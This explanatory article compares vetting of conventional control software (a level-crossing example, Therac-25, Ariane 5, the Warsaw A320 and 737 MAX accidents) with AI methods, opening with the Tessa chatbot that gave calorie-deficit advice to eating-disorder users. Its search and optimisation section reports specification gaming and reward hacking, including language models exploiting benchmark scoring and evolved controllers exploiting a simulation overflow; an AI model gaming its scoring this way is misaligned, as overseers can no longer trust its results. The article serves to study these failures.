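# Unvetted answers from AI in safety-critical systems, and how the risk differs from faults in control software

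## Stored answers and generated answers

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, reactor shutdown systems and radiation therapy machines. Most of them depend on control software, which reads sensors or commands and operates equipment by rules its developers wrote. Engineers can read those rules before anyone relies on them. Many artificial intelligence (AI) methods work out a response only at the moment of use, so a system can run exactly as built and still give a response that nobody has reviewed. This can also happen in systems that only give advice. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered one such system, a chatbot, on its website until May 2023. While in service, the chatbot changed from giving answers written in advance to generating them at the moment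 of use.

### The Tessa chatbot

Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver Body Positive, a prevention course, to young women at risk of an eating disorder. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as healthy eating, exercise and critical comments. X2AI, a company later called Cass, ran the software. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, said that "all of the responses were pre-programmed" because AI was not ready for this population (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

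Replies written in advance can still be wrong. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes six months of reading transcripts. One user, invited to list some good things about themselves, wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends or achievements. The scripted reply was "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, and the chatbot praised their hard work. Seven reviewers read up to 52,129 user comments in at most 60 hours, and the team rewrote the replies that didn't fit. They found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments that came in after March 10, 2020, but "minor" is the team's own judgement, because they used no scoring rubric and did not measure agreement between reviewers. The work was feasible because the replies formed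 a finite list and each correction applied to every later user.

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, which composes new text. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had experienced an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, reproduced the problem. NEDA disabled Tessa on May 30.

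Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, according to the Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That is one in a thousand, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use because many of the weekend's visitors had come to test the chatbot, and the 25,000 probably includes the messages they sent.

The people responsible gave conflicting accounts of the change. After the new feature was added, a NEDA spokesperson told Motherboard, a technology news site, that Tessa was rule-based. After the takedown, NEDA told Cheddar, for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, that someone had hacked the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, described a closed system in Yahoo Life's *An eating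 disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023): "If you asked or said, x, it would reply y." Rauws at first did not say whether Tessa had generative features, but then confirmed in the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that Cass had added an AI component in 2022, and said its contract allowed this. Thompson replied that nobody had consulted NEDA and that NEDA had not authorised the change.

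By then both sides accepted that the feature existed, and the hacking explanation had been dropped. What NEDA knew is less clear. Rauws said NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023, but Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

A separate dispute concerns a passage from October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who directs another eating disorders association, sent in screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws told Michigan Public that it was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it or that it belonged to the original program. Both could be right. Chan and colleagues mention that some of the company's own modules ran alongside Body Positive, and the line may have come from one of those, though this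 is a guess. If Rauws is right, users received a stored text that specialists in eating disorders would have struck out. Anyone with access to a script can read it before use, but that doesn't ensure that somebody competent reads it and judges it well.

Ostroff said it made no difference to her whether the chatbot was rule-based or generative, because the effect on a person with an eating disorder is the same. She is right about the harm, but the repair differs because an operator can find and delete a scripted line, whereas a generated one may never appear in the same words again. Some later eating disorder chatbots still use rules, including the one tested in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* and the one surveyed in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*.

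### What vetting covers

A stored answer is one that was written, or determined by an explicit reviewed rule, before the system went into use. A generated answer is one the system works out at run time by inference, search, a learned function or sampling (a random draw among possible outputs). An answer is vetted if a competent reviewer has judged it acceptable for the situation in which the system gives it. An answer is unvetted if it reaches a person or a machine and nobody has vetted either the answer or a rule that determines it.

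The situation is part of the definition because the same words can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The Wall Street Journal noted that doctors consider losing one to two pounds a week generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but inappropriate for someone with anorexia. Rauws said in Cass's defence that the new feature used only authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Neither measure amounts to vetting, because guidance that is sound for the general public can still be wrong for visitors to an eating disorders website.

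A stored answer can also be wrong for the situation in which it is sent. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, object that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the original version contained an AI algorithm that judged the tone of users' comments. Tessa's designers themselves call it a hybrid. Sharp, Torous and West use the "great qualities" reply as their example, but it is a weak one because Chan and colleagues present that reply as a standard scripted line and list tone detection among the remedies. In a better example from the same transcripts, the software classed "No, sorry" as a yes and sent the reply meant for people who had agreed. That reply was stored, but it was unvetted for this situation because the designers had written it for a different one.

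In safety engineering, a hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command. Some definitions are wider. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, uses "potential source of harm", and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses "a real or potential condition that can lead to a harm". In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stress that hazards lie in a system's environment. They explain that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

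Reviewers need something to judge a response against, such as a specification, which is a written statement of what a system must and must not do. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word more narrowly, for how the system is to work, and call the desired effects on the environment "requirements", such as holding an aircraft's altitude within a given range. The definition used here covers both. Thompson said that the dieting advice was against NEDA policy, so NEDA had the material for at least one line of a specification. The public accounts mention no test of the new feature against that policy before the feature went live.

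### From lookup table to agent

Systems differ in how much people write beforehand and how much they leave to the machine. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with those that leave the least to the machine.

| System | What people write | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The entries, or a method for computing them before use | Which entry fits the present input |
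| Written program | Every rule, as code | The result of those rules for the present input |
| Rule-based expert system | Facts and if-then rules taken from specialists | Which rules apply, and what they imply together |
| Planner | The possible actions, their effects, and a goal or scoring formula | Which actions to take, and in what order |
| Learned function | The model's structure, the training data and a measure of error | The numerical settings, during training; then an output for each input |
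| Language model | The same, plus further training for particular tasks and written instructions | The numerical settings; then the wording of each reply |
| Agent | A goal, a set of tools and limits on their use | Each next step, in the light of what the last one did |

Even a lookup table can hold answers that no person wrote. ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that advise a change of height or direction when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance, to score every possible advisory for each state of the two aircraft. In flight, the system selects the advisory with the highest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that an incorrect advisory could send a pilot toward the other aircraft. The scores are stored in a large table before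 take-off, so a reviewer can look up any entry.

That table was too large for the avionics of the time. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) therefore used a neural network, a learned function built from layers of simple calculations, to approximate the version of the table for uncrewed aircraft. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a network of this kind needs a thousandth of the storage and performs comparably in simulation. A pilot might notice no difference, but a reviewer now has, instead of the entries themselves, a calculation that approximates them more closely in some parts of the table than in others.

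EU law uses a different distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, separate AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs, from software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". Ordinary spreadsheets and database queries fall outside the definition. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis fall inside it because they combine specialists' encoded knowledge into a conclusion about a given patient. A chess program that uses minimax looks ahead through moves and counter-moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the move that holds up best against the strongest reply. The guidelines exclude such a program as a "classical heuristic", although they list search methods among AI techniques a few pages earlier. They also exclude some machine-learning models that only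 speed up an established physics simulation. Exclusion from the definition does not mean that a program's answers have been vetted, since no reviewer saw the chess program's move before the program played it.

According to the IET, developers of conventional systems derive behaviour from a higher-level specification and encode it directly, whereas in machine learning the training data determine the behaviour. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how an algorithm trains a vision system by adjusting millions or billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors on its training examples. People choose the examples and decide what counts as an error, but they do not choose the numbers. Language models are first trained in a similar way, typically to predict the next word in a text, and developers then train them further for particular tasks.

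One product can occupy several rows. After the 2022 upgrade, Tessa still contained the hand-written Body Positive sessions alongside a feature that composed its own replies, and visitors had no obvious way to tell which had produced a given message. An agent's generated answers are actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and they can take effect before anyone has read them.

### Predictable, repeatable and vetted

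The IET's 2022 summary, *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, defines AI as software for problems "that it was not specifically programmed for". A pocket calculator would fit this definition only on a loose reading. Nobody listed 48,613 + 7,958 in advance, but the designers wrote down the rule for addition, and a reviewer who has checked that rule and the limits on the size of the numbers has approved every sum the calculator can give. The sums are therefore stored answers in the sense defined above.

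The chess program also follows explicit rules. A reviewer can confirm that it always picks the move with the best score without learning whether that move is good. A neural network is literally a fixed list of multiplications and additions, and a reviewer can likewise check that the software performs them correctly without learning whether its output suits the situation. The important question is whether approving the rules also means approving the responses. The answer is less clear for long conventional programs than for a calculator. The IET acknowledges that only fairly simple algorithms can be verified exhaustively, and that for others engineers also rely on the software behaving predictably across a known range of inputs.

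Whether a system's answers are random is separate from whether anyone has vetted them. Many language models choose among likely next words partly by chance, so the same question can bring different answers, but this is not the whole problem. A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output, and predictable if people can tell beforehand, from their understanding of it, what it will do. A trained network whose settings no longer change is normally repeatable; the IET says that training yields "a deterministic algorithm". The National Academies reproduces a picture of a school bus, with changes too slight for the eye to notice, which an image-recognition network called AlexNet labels an ostrich. The same network will give that picture the same label every time. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce and study the mistake, but the answer was neither predictable nor vetted.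 Conversely, a program that picks at random from ten greetings, each of which a reviewer has approved for the occasion, is not repeatable, but all its output is vetted.

Repeatability also lasts only while the system stays the same. Some systems keep learning in use, and the European Commission notes that the same input may later produce a different result. Others change when a supplier updates them. Sharp and colleagues warn against assuming that a chatbot's trial results will still hold after a software upgrade. Tessa had done well in a clinical trial with a six-month follow-up, but the version tested could give only the answers its designers had written.

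## How control software is vetted, and how it still fails

Vetting conventional control software starts before anyone writes code, by identifying the harm that the equipment could do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the usual steps in general terms in *Assurance of AI Systems*, following a scheme proposed for certifying future civil aircraft in the United States. A small invented example can illustrate all the steps. At a level crossing, where a road runs across a railway track, a signal faces approaching trains and a separate mechanism lowers a barrier across the road. The program that sets the signal has three yes/no inputs (whether a train is approaching, whether the barrier is down and whether there is an obstacle on the crossing) and one output, red or green.

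### From hazards to code

Engineers begin by looking for hazards. In one common method, HAZOP, they ask, for each output, what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. A wrong green signal could send a train over the crossing while the road is open (hazard A) or while something is standing on the track (hazard B). A wrong red delays the train, and if it happens often, people may lose patience and walk round the barrier onto the track (hazard B again). Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby say that hazard analysis is "not an exact science" and depends on skill and experience.

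The engineers then remove or reduce each hazard. A bridge would remove both hazards, whereas a signal only makes them less likely. Protective equipment brings its own hazards, since an obstacle detector can fail, so engineers keep the parts that safety depends on small and separate from everything else. For example, a display of train times for waiting motorists should not be able to interfere with the signal.

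The requirements, which come next, are the effects that the system should have on the world. The crossing has two: no train enters unless the barrier is down and the crossing is clear, and a train can pass when both conditions hold. Without the second, a signal stuck at red would be acceptable. Both requirements depend on assumptions, for example that drivers obey a red signal, that the signal is far enough from the crossing for a train to stop, and that the barrier stays down until the train has passed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such assumptions about the environment are often the hardest part of the project and the most prone to mistakes. Validation, which means checking that the requirements would make the crossing safe, remains a matter of judgement.

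The specification, in their narrower sense, then states how the system will meet the requirements. For the crossing, it is one sentence: the signal is green when a train is approaching, the barrier is down and there is no obstacle, and red otherwise. The three yes/no inputs can combine in only eight ways, so a reviewer can read every response the program will give.

| Case | Train approaching | Barrier down | Obstacle present | Signal | Reason, and hazard if any |
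|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Red | The road is open, and the detector may have missed a train (A) |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Red | Road traffic is crossing, and the detector may have missed a train (A, B) |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Red | With no train expected, the barrier may rise at any moment (A) |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Red | Something is on the track (B) |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Red | The road is still open (A) |
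| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Red | The road is open and the track is occupied (A, B) |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Green | Neither hazard is present, so the train may pass |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Red | A vehicle is trapped between the barriers (B) |

A reviewer might argue about case 3, because green would do no harm while the barrier stays down. Case 7 deserves the most time. It is the only case that lets a train through, so any input that wrongly turns another case into case 7 can kill someone. The table also doesn't cover what happens if a pedestrian ducks under the barrier after the train has passed the signal. The program correctly changes the signal to red, but the driver never sees it.

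Each added yes/no input doubles the number of cases, so thirty inputs give more than a billion. For programs of ordinary size, reviewers therefore approve the rules and the reasons behind them rather than go through every case.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Once the requirements have passed validation, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the remaining work into three verification tasks.

To check intent, a reviewer determines whether the specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions about the environment. For the crossing, the reviewer confirms that the signal is green only when the barrier is down and the track is clear, and that a train does get a green when it should.

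Code is correct if it meets its specification. The core of the crossing program is a single line, `green = train and barrier and not obstacle`, so an engineer can run all eight cases and compare the results with the table. For larger programs, engineers can use formal methods, in which they express the specification and the code in mathematical logic and prove that the two agree. Harper points out in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* that such methods give developers a way to define a system, but not a way to decide what system to define.

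Innocuity means that any code no requirement called for can do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that installs a whole software library to use a few trigonometric functions. At the crossing, such code might be a maintenance mode that lets a technician hold the signal at green to test the lamp. Running the eight cases would not reveal the mode, because it does not depend on the three inputs.

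The engineers collect all this in an assurance case. Its top claim might be that trains hit people or vehicles at this crossing less often than a stated limit. Smaller claims support it (the barrier switch is reliable, the code matches the table), and each rests on evidence such as test records or inspection reports. Testing alone cannot prove the top claim, because the failure rates that regulators want for critical systems are far too low to measure by testing.

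Accidents still happen. The four below show different ways the vetting process fails, although the categories overlap and most of the accidents had several causes.

### A coding and design fault: Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) describe program faults that account for three of the overdoses. They could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the other three.

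The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected the entry. Meanwhile the program was setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but one routine turned this check off after running once. A correction finished within the eight seconds therefore appeared on the screen without changing the beam settings. Another part of the program did read the correction and moved the equipment in the beam's path into position for electrons, while the beam was still set for X-rays. Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same sequence gave another patient at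 the clinic a fatal overdose.

A different fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A one-byte variable controlled whether the program checked the position of a part called the upper collimator, and any value except zero meant "check". The program added one to it on every pass through the set-up routine. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the value returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" on such a pass, and the beam came on while the machine was still arranged for lining up the patient with a light.

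The crossing program could fail in a similar way. Suppose it reads the barrier switch, spends a second checking the obstacle detector, and then sets the signal using the old barrier reading. If the barrier rises in that second, the program shows the green signal for case 7 when the crossing is in case 5. The table is correct, but the program has applied the wrong line. An engineer who tests the eight cases with the inputs held constant will not find the fault.

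AECL had little to check its code against. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the company appeared to lack software specifications and a test plan. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the figure.

The earlier Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Students trained on one at the University of Chicago, and its fuses blew whenever a new class started, then stopped blowing for months. Nobody received an overdose, because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL did not duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner consider this decision and the generally unsafe design more important than either bug. Leveson (2017) makes the general point in *The Therac-25* that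 software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because its safety depends on the system that contains it.

### Reused code outside its assumptions: Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the breakup to software that had worked well on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

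The inertial reference system measured the rocket's position and movement. Part of its software aligned the instruments before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

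During those 40 seconds, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number could not reach that limit so early in an Ariane 4 flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit. The programmers had looked at seven variables with this risk and protected four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin.

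The conversion failed and the computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Ariane 5 had no requirement for the alignment code to run in flight, and nobody had established that running it was harmless, a property Bloomfield and Rushby call innocuity. Validation also failed, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the failure.

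An operator could repeat the mistake by moving the crossing program to a line with faster trains. The code would still match the same eight cases. But a train could no longer stop in the distance between the signal and the crossing, and the program doesn't include that distance.

### A requirement that was met but wrong: Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

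An A320 slows down using ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the software allowed them to deploy only when the aircraft was "on ground", a condition its designers had to define using sensor measurements. The reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

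The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and came in fast, banking to the right against an expected crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds and 755 metres later. During those nine seconds the aircraft was rolling along the runway but did not meet the software's definition of being on the ground. The wheels probably slid on the water from the start, which would explain why the wheel-speed condition did not help. The spoilers and reversers worked as soon as the left shock absorber was compressed. The investigators estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway than it had left.

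Whether this was a software accident is disputed. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had accepted a tailwind well above the permitted limit and could still have broken off the landing. The commission treated the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. A later analysis described by the University of Bielefeld found that some fundamental causal factors appear in the official account but not in its list of causes. On both readings, the software did what its designers had specified, but the definition did not fit a landing on one wheel. The crew could not override the software. The commission asked Airbus to consider an emergency override, although this would also let a pilot deploy the spoilers in the air by mistake.

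Checking the code against its specification would not have found this. The equivalent at the crossing would be a specification that counts something as an obstacle only if it weighs more than 500 kilograms. The detector would then report every car but miss a cyclist who had fallen on the track, and the program would show green, as specified.

### An unsafe interaction: 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. It relied on readings from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157.

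MCAS followed its rule each time. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Indonesian investigators said the malfunction set off a series of interactions that the crew did not understand or know how to resolve (quoted in AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). They listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

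Bloomfield and Rushby class both the MAX accidents and the Ariane 5 failure as system failures, which arise when parts that meet their own requirements combine badly, or when one faulty part sets off such a combination. The second description fits the MAX accidents better, because the sensor gave wrong readings.

If the crossing's barrier switch jams in the "down" position, the program treats case 5 as case 7. The program's designers might have accepted that risk because a signaller watches the crossing by camera and can stop the train. The crossing's safety would then depend on how quickly the signaller notices, which nobody can determine by reading the program.

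### How many accidents begin with the requirements

Leveson, who has investigated accidents or read reports on them for 30 years, says that almost all software-related accidents have involved flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She adds that most standards for safety-critical software still focus on whether the code was built properly. Her judgement deserves weight, but she gives no count or list of the accidents and no rule for classifying them.

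The share of accidents attributed to flawed requirements depends heavily on how investigators classify causes. An investigator could trace the Ariane 5 failure to an unprotected conversion in the code or to a trajectory missing from the requirements, and the Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors". The share might also be high because code checking works. If engineers remove most coding faults before use, the remaining accidents will mostly have other causes, and in that case the figure is no reason to check code less. The evidence supports the claim that flawed requirements are a leading cause of serious software accidents, but not any particular percentage.

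### Finding the rule and changing it

In all four cases, investigators could identify the rule the software had followed. The Inquiry Board recovered both inertial units from the wreckage, read out their memories, found the conversion in the code and reproduced the failure in simulation. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error message at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

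Once people know the rule, they can say what a change will do. AECL's first remedy for the editing fault was to have hospitals remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. To fix the Yakima fault, the company made the program set the variable to a fixed nonzero value so that it could never roll over. The Ariane board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the 737 MAX's revised software compares two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more for a set time. The software also lets MCAS activate only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counteract it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that turning MCAS off is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it.

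After an earlier overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL concluded that a microswitch had failed. It modified the machines and claimed to have improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000, but more overdoses followed. In February 1987 an FDA official accepted that the company's plan would probably correct the faults found in Tyler, but was not convinced that the program contained no others. The FDA then required a hardware interlock that would block the beam whatever the program did. Correcting one rule does not show that the unexamined rules are right, and in a badly structured program it may change how they behave. In the crossing program, an engineer who changes one case can reread the other seven to determine whether they are still correct.

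## How AI methods reach answers nobody reviewed

None of the five AI methods described here has a list of cases like the one for the level crossing. The methods differ in where an unforeseen answer enters and in how much a reviewer could have done about it.

### Rule-based inference

In a rule-based expert system, a program called an inference engine compares the facts of a case with rules written by specialists. When a rule's conditions are met, the engine adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and it repeats this until no rule adds anything new. A specialist can read every rule, but several rules acting together can produce an unforeseen answer in a case that nobody had in mind.

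*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) gives an example of two rules that both look right but can produce a contradiction. One classifies anyone enrolled in a graduate course as a graduate student, and the other classifies anyone enrolled in an undergraduate course as an undergraduate. If a student enrols in one course of each type, the system concludes that the student is both a graduate student and an undergraduate, which is supposed to be impossible. To find the problem, a reviewer would have to think of a student who takes both types of course.

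In medicine such a clash can affect a patient's dose. ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford on chemotherapy. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules by listing every combination of their conditions. The paper's worked example is the dose of Cytoxan when given as part of a particular drug combination. Three yes/no conditions decide the dose, so there are eight cases, as in the level crossing example.

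| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First cycle of treatment | First cycle after major radiation | Dose the rules give |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 250 mg per square metre of body surface |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 mg, lowered for the blood counts (two rules agree) |
| No | Yes | No | Previous dose plus 50 mg |
| Yes | Yes | No | No rule applies |
| No | No | Yes | 250 mg or the previous dose, whichever is smaller |
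| Yes | No | Yes | Two rules disagree |
| No | No | No | Previous dose plus 50 mg |
| Yes | No | No | No rule applies |

In the sixth case, one rule lowers the dose because of the patient's blood counts and the other doesn't. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on which rule it tried first. While the team was building the real system, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts, most of them caused by rules labeled with the wrong drug or treatment.

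Three yes/no findings give eight combinations, which are easy to list, but forty give 2<sup>40</sup>, about 1.1 trillion. One expert system that Preece and colleagues discuss has 144 rules and 49 inputs with three possible values each, which gives 3<sup>49</sup> combinations, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Not every combination needs checking, because many inputs are unrelated. A tool called COVER skipped combinations of unrelated inputs and used only about 11,000 to look for gaps in the 144-rule system. Another tool, KB-Reducer, needed ten hours on a 1980s workstation to trace the chains of reasoning in a system of 570 rules.

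Review therefore comes closer to covering the answers of rule-based inference than those of the other methods. The tools find contradictions, gaps and redundant rules. They cannot detect a conclusion that follows consistently from the rules but is medically wrong, so Preece and colleagues recommend using them before testing, not instead of it.

### Search and optimisation

A search program needs a range of possible solutions, a way to predict what each would do, and a formula that scores the result. It generates candidates, scores them and uses the best ones to look for better ones. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, copies the highest-scoring candidates with small random changes and repeats this for many generations.

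An AI method can produce an unforeseen answer wherever its scoring formula differs from what the designer wanted. Unless the formula penalises a solution that the designer would have forbidden, the method scores it like any other. When a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt was trying to evolve control software for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the search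 to take many generations, but almost at once it produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

The controllers had exploited a fault in the simulation. They produced a force too large for the program to store, and the program recorded it as zero, much as the one-byte variable in the Therac-25 went from 255 back to zero. Zero force meant no stress on anything, so the controllers received a perfect score. On a real carrier, a controller that applied the largest possible force could have torn the aircraft apart.

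Even someone who wrote every line of a search program may not know what it will find. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result from computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. Feldt ran his search in a laboratory, grew suspicious of the scores and found the fault before anyone built anything. When a planner searches for its next action during operation, the result can take effect before anyone checks it.

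Developers also use optimisation to train language models, with similar results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings and found that all of them sometimes exploited the scoring. It also compared four pairs of open-source models that differed in reasoning training, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers reached by trial and error. This training made models 32% to 170% more likely to exploit the scoring. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its setting, or letting it give up on a task, lowered the rate substantially but not to zero.

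By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by two of Anthropic's Claude models and an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two results are compatible because gaming depends heavily on the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's exploit rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A score of zero on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about tasks it doesn't include.

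### Learned functions

Training adjusts the numbers in a learned function's formula until its outputs are close to the correct answers for the training examples. The function's behaviour on inputs between or beyond those examples depends on the form of the formula and the details of the training.

Matching a set of examples doesn't settle what a function returns for other inputs, as an invented case shows. Suppose the function should turn 0 into 0, 1 into 1 and 2 into 2. The formula *f*(*x*) = *x* fits all three examples. So does *g*(*x*) = *x* + 5*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added part equals zero at those points. But given 1.5, *f* returns 1.5 and *g* returns −0.375, and given 3, *f* returns 3 and *g* returns 33. Both formulas have zero error on the three examples, so that error gives no reason to prefer either.

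Developers deal with this by keeping some examples out of training and testing the function on them. A test at 1.5 would reveal the error in *g*. But the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so if that source contains only numbers from 0 to 2, no test will use 3.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines a function's true error as the probability that it gives a wrong answer to an input drawn at random from the whole range it is meant to handle. Nobody can calculate the true error, because nobody has a complete description of that range. The error on a test set is a good estimate only while the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

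That resemblance ends when conditions change. Suppose the level crossing's obstacle detector is a camera with a neural network, and its developers trained it on pictures taken between May and October. In January the track is white with snow, and so is a car that has stood there for an hour. A lookup table with no entry for this scene would return nothing, and engineers could make the signal show red in that case. The network returns an output for any picture, and here the output may be "clear". If it is, the control program shows green, as case 7 requires.

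Developers may also discover only after training what a function has learned to rely on. Mohseni and colleagues describe a network trained to steer a car. A later analysis found that it responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles, which are sensible things for a driver to look at, although nobody had written a rule telling the network to use them.

Errors can also come from adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to produce a wrong answer. In a 2026 blog post for the Royal Society, the mathematician Desmond Higham shows a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being". After he and his colleagues changed some of the pixels, a state-of-the-art AI system read "not" as "now", although the two scans look the same to a person. Higham writes that all AI classifiers seem to be vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

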